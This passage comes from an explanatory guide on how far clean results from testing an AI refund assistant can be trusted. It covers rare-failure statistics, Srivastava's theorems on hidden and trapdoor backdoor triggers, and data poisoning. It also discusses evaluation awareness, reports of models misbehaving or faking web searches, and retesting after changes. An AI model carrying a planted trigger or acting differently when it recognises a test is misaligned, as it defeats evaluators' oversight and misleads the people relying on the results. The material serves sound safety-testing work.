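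### Attackers and unusual customers

The rule of three applies only if the tested questions are a random sample of those the assistant will receive, but attackers choose their messages. Suppose one message in ten million always gets a refund promise. A test of 3,000 random messages would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows the message would succeed on every try.

The other part of the test covers attackers to some extent, because the tester sent their strongest message for each of ten goals 217 times. The limit for each message is 3/217, or 1.4%. A claim about all ten at once has to allow for ten chances of a misleading result, which raises the limit to 2.4%. It would be wrong to pool the 2,170 tries and claim a limit of 0.14%, because they cover only ten messages and an eleventh could still work every time.

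Customers' questions may also differ from those in the sample. Suppose only 3 of the 3,000 test questions were about gifts, and the assistant answered all three correctly. Three correct answers exclude only failure rates above 63% for gift questions. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the shortcut 3/n needs a sample of more than about 30.) If gifts make up 20% of refund questions after Christmas, the overall failure rate could then reach about 13% without contradicting the test.

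OpenAI has compared forecasts of this kind with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. They used the rate of bad responses to forecast the new model's rate after release. Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

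Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses the model would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and they later found a rate of 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The shop's tester should therefore be wary of a test copy whose order lookup returns made-up data.

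Williams and colleagues report that an automated audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.0004% on the rate of a new behaviour. Their threshold is 0.00286%, nearly seven times as high, because they assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They also note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%.

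### Estimating failures too rare to see

A tester who can see token probabilities can learn more from a test that finds no failures, because the probabilities show how close each message came to causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the chance of a bad response to each message, then extrapolate from the highest of these.

In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 messages has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a refund promise, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. The natural logarithms of these chances are −13.8 and −11.5, so testing ten times as many messages multiplied the logarithm by 0.83. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the most dangerous of 100,000 messages has a chance of about one in 3,000 (a logarithm of −8.0).

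Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest chances in the sample. When they used 900 messages to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes later messages come from the same source as the tested ones, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. The shop's tester can't see the assistant's token probabilities, so applying the method to the assistant would take more work than applying it to the surrogate.

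### Triggers that are rare in testing and common in use

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) examines systems that fail on inputs that are rare in testing but common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car sold to someone in a snowy region after little testing in snow. In his mathematical model, inputs called triggers turn on a hidden switch that causes harmful behaviour. On all other inputs, the system behaves exactly like a safe one.

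Let e be the share of test inputs that are triggers, and h the chance of missing all of them that the tester is willing to accept. The number of random queries needed is about

ln(1/h)/e.

For e = 1 in 10,000 and h = 5%, the formula gives about 30,000 queries. It is the rule of three solved for the number of queries, but Srivastava then asks how wrong a tester might be about the harm in use, where triggers make up a larger share, d. He proves three results, each for a different kind of tester or trigger.

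The first applies to a passive tester, who draws m test inputs at random. If the test contains no trigger, a safe system and an unsafe one give the same responses, so any estimate of the harm must be wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava shows that the average error, in the worse of the two cases, is at least

(d × L/4) × (1 − e)^m,

where L is the difference in harm between trigger inputs and others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose triggers make up 10% of inputs in use and 1 in 10,000 in testing, and L is 1. After 1,000 queries the error is at least 2.3 percentage points, while the true harm is either 0 or 10%. After 30,000 queries this minimum falls to 0.12 points.

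An adaptive tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier responses. For this case, Srivastava uses a hash function to scatter the triggers across all possible inputs, much like choosing them at random. Every new input then has the same chance e of being a trigger, however the tester chose it. The minimum error becomes (e × L/4) × (1 − m × e).

The third result uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Each input has two parts and is a trigger if the function turns the second part into the first. Someone with the trapdoor can compute a matching second part for any first part, so every input in use can be a trigger. A tester without the trapdoor has almost no chance of finding a trigger.

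### How much the theorems prove

Srivastava states that these are worst cases and don't imply that ordinary trained models have such triggers. The scattered triggers are especially unlike ordinary failures. If the shop's assistant gives in to one angry customer's message, it will probably give in to similar ones, and a tester can use near misses to find them. Adaptive search relies on such patterns, which the hash function removes.

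The result for adaptive testers is also weak. With e at 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 queries, it guarantees a minimum error of only about 0.002 percentage points. Because the hash function scatters the triggers evenly, they are on average as rare in use as in testing. A tester who reported "no risk" would be wrong by an average of 0.01 points. That could still mean 100 failures in a million uses, which matters if each failure is serious, but it doesn't show that a skilled tester would miss a large risk. Srivastava remarks that the gap between testing and use is large only when someone in the deployment has privileged information, as in the trapdoor case.

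The trapdoor result applies only if somebody built the function into the model and then supplies the triggers when the model is in use. A malicious supplier could do both, but an accidental fault is very unlikely to meet these conditions. The tester must also be unable to compute the function, because otherwise they could pick any second part, calculate the first and have a trigger. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

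Srivastava concludes that white-box testing can get around these barriers, but he gives the white-box tester two other advantages. One is a sample of real inputs from use, which the black-box tester doesn't get. In the trapdoor example, every input in that sample is a trigger, so a black-box tester who had the sample could expose the fault by sending just one of them.

A tester with access to the model's internals could also use a probe, a program that reads the hidden switch from them, if its error rates are known. Measuring those rates normally requires examples of the triggers, which the tester is still looking for. Even if the probe is right 90% of the time on both triggers and other inputs, Srivastava's guarantee requires about 1.5 million samples from use, and as many from testing, to estimate the harm to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A black-box tester with real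 inputs could get the same precision by sending about 18,400 of them and counting the failures.

The theorem is therefore a better argument for giving testers real inputs than for giving them the weights. Internal access can still help testers trace causes and strengthen attacks, but the shop's old chats would do more to make a clean result informative.

### Planted triggers

An attacker who can alter the training data may be able to plant a trigger. The Japan AI Safety Institute considers poisoned data very hard to identify after training without access to that data, and says red teaming has similar difficulty. Once a particular trigger is known, though, a red team can check whether it works. The institute also recommends monitoring the live system for trigger inputs and abnormal behaviour, since these may first appear in use.

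Lamerton and Roger's recent experiment with a secret loyalty is evidence that examining outputs alone can miss a planted behaviour. A test of the shop's assistant that finds nothing can't rule out something similar, such as a phrase in the fine-tuning data that unlocks a discount.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can itself be a trigger if the model responds differently to input that looks like a test. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It cited obvious signs in its reasoning, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

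Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same distinction inside six open-weight models. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, a simple measurement of the activations at each model's best layer could identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Part of this may reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chats. Yet a judge found no mention of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's responses, so a tester can't assume from a model's silence that it hasn't recognised the test.

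It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites 2026 work by Knecht and colleagues that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

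Some evidence comes from commercial models. A FAR.AI talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed an internal pattern associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said it was being tested, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess the alignment of another model for a similar reason.

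Researchers have also trained such behaviour into models deliberately. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in use. Changing the model's activations could make it act during a test as if it were in use. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams removed all detectable mentions of testing from the reasoning of a similar model. It still used type hints more often in tests, with a gap of 7.0%, and a smaller model kept a gap of 65.3%. These results show that a difference can persist without any detectable written sign of it, but not how often ordinary training produces such a difference.

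The best precaution for the shop's tester is to write as customers do. When Williams and colleagues built conversations from real user messages, models judged them to be tests at most 2.6 times as often as they did real traffic. Strings produced by gradient search look nothing like a customer's message, so if the assistant refuses them, the tester learns less about how it treats customers.

### Whether knowing the model type helps

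Knowing which model a system uses helps only a little in finding planted triggers. The tester can look for reports of tampering with that version and try any known triggers on the downloaded base model. But testing the base model can't reveal a trigger that entered through the shop's fine-tuning data, and the model family's published weaknesses don't help find a customised trigger.

Knowing the model helps more with judging whether it might recognize a test, because developers increasingly report this behavior. Anthropic writes that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes recognizes a test without mentioning it. A tester who learns that a product uses such a model has good reason to replace standard test questions with real customer messages.

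With an open-weight model, the tester can also measure which messages look most like tests to the surrogate and rewrite those. Heidari and colleagues followed two models through several stages of training. The base versions already distinguished tests from real use, and the first stage of fine-tuning made the distinction clearer. The internal pattern behind it barely changed after that, so it may also survive the shop's fine-tuning, although the experiment didn't include training for a narrow product. Such measurements would help the tester write more natural messages, but they wouldn't reveal whether the shop's assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test.

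### How long a clean result remains valid

A clean result applies to the system as it was during the test. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists changes to the model's parameters, the system prompt and the security measures among the reasons to test again. The table applies these reasons to the shop and adds two changes outside the system.

| What changes | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
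|---|---|---|
| Model version or fine-tuning | New weights can change any response | The whole test |
| Hidden instructions | The assistant may apply the refund policy differently | All ten goals and the random questions |
| Output filter | It may let through promises that it used to block | All ten goals, starting with messages that got the stock apology |
| Tools or help pages | The assistant can read new text or take new actions | Every goal that involves them |
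| Customers | The old questions no longer represent the new ones | A fresh random sample |
| Known attacks | The tester never tried the new method | A new search, even if the system is the same |

The shop may not announce all of these changes, so the tester still needs the routine checks for drift. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may have come from updates to the system prompt. It is another reason to spread a test over several days.

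New information can also change a conclusion. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Likewise, the shop's tester should withdraw a clean report if a customer later produces a genuine screenshot of a refund promise from the week of the test.

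### What the tester can write

Suppose the shop supplied 3,000 past refund questions and the tester ran both parts of the test in one week. They could defend this sentence:

"We tested the assistant from 2 to 6 March. We sent it 3,000 refund questions chosen at random from last year's chats, and for each of ten goals, we sent our strongest message 217 times. We found no failures under the attached criteria. For the system as tested, we can exclude with 95% confidence a failure rate above 0.1% on such refund questions. We can also exclude, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 2.4% for any of the ten messages."

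The figures assume that the tries were independent and the judge missed nothing, so the report should give evidence for both assumptions. It should also state that the tester used only the public chat window and did not see the fine-tuning data, so a planted trigger remains possible.

An overclaim can sound just as careful:

"After more than 5,000 attempts, we are 95% confident that attackers will succeed less than 0.1% of the time."

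This sentence combines two different tests and applies the limit for ordinary customers' questions to attackers. Most of those 5,000 attempts came from people only asking whether they could return something.
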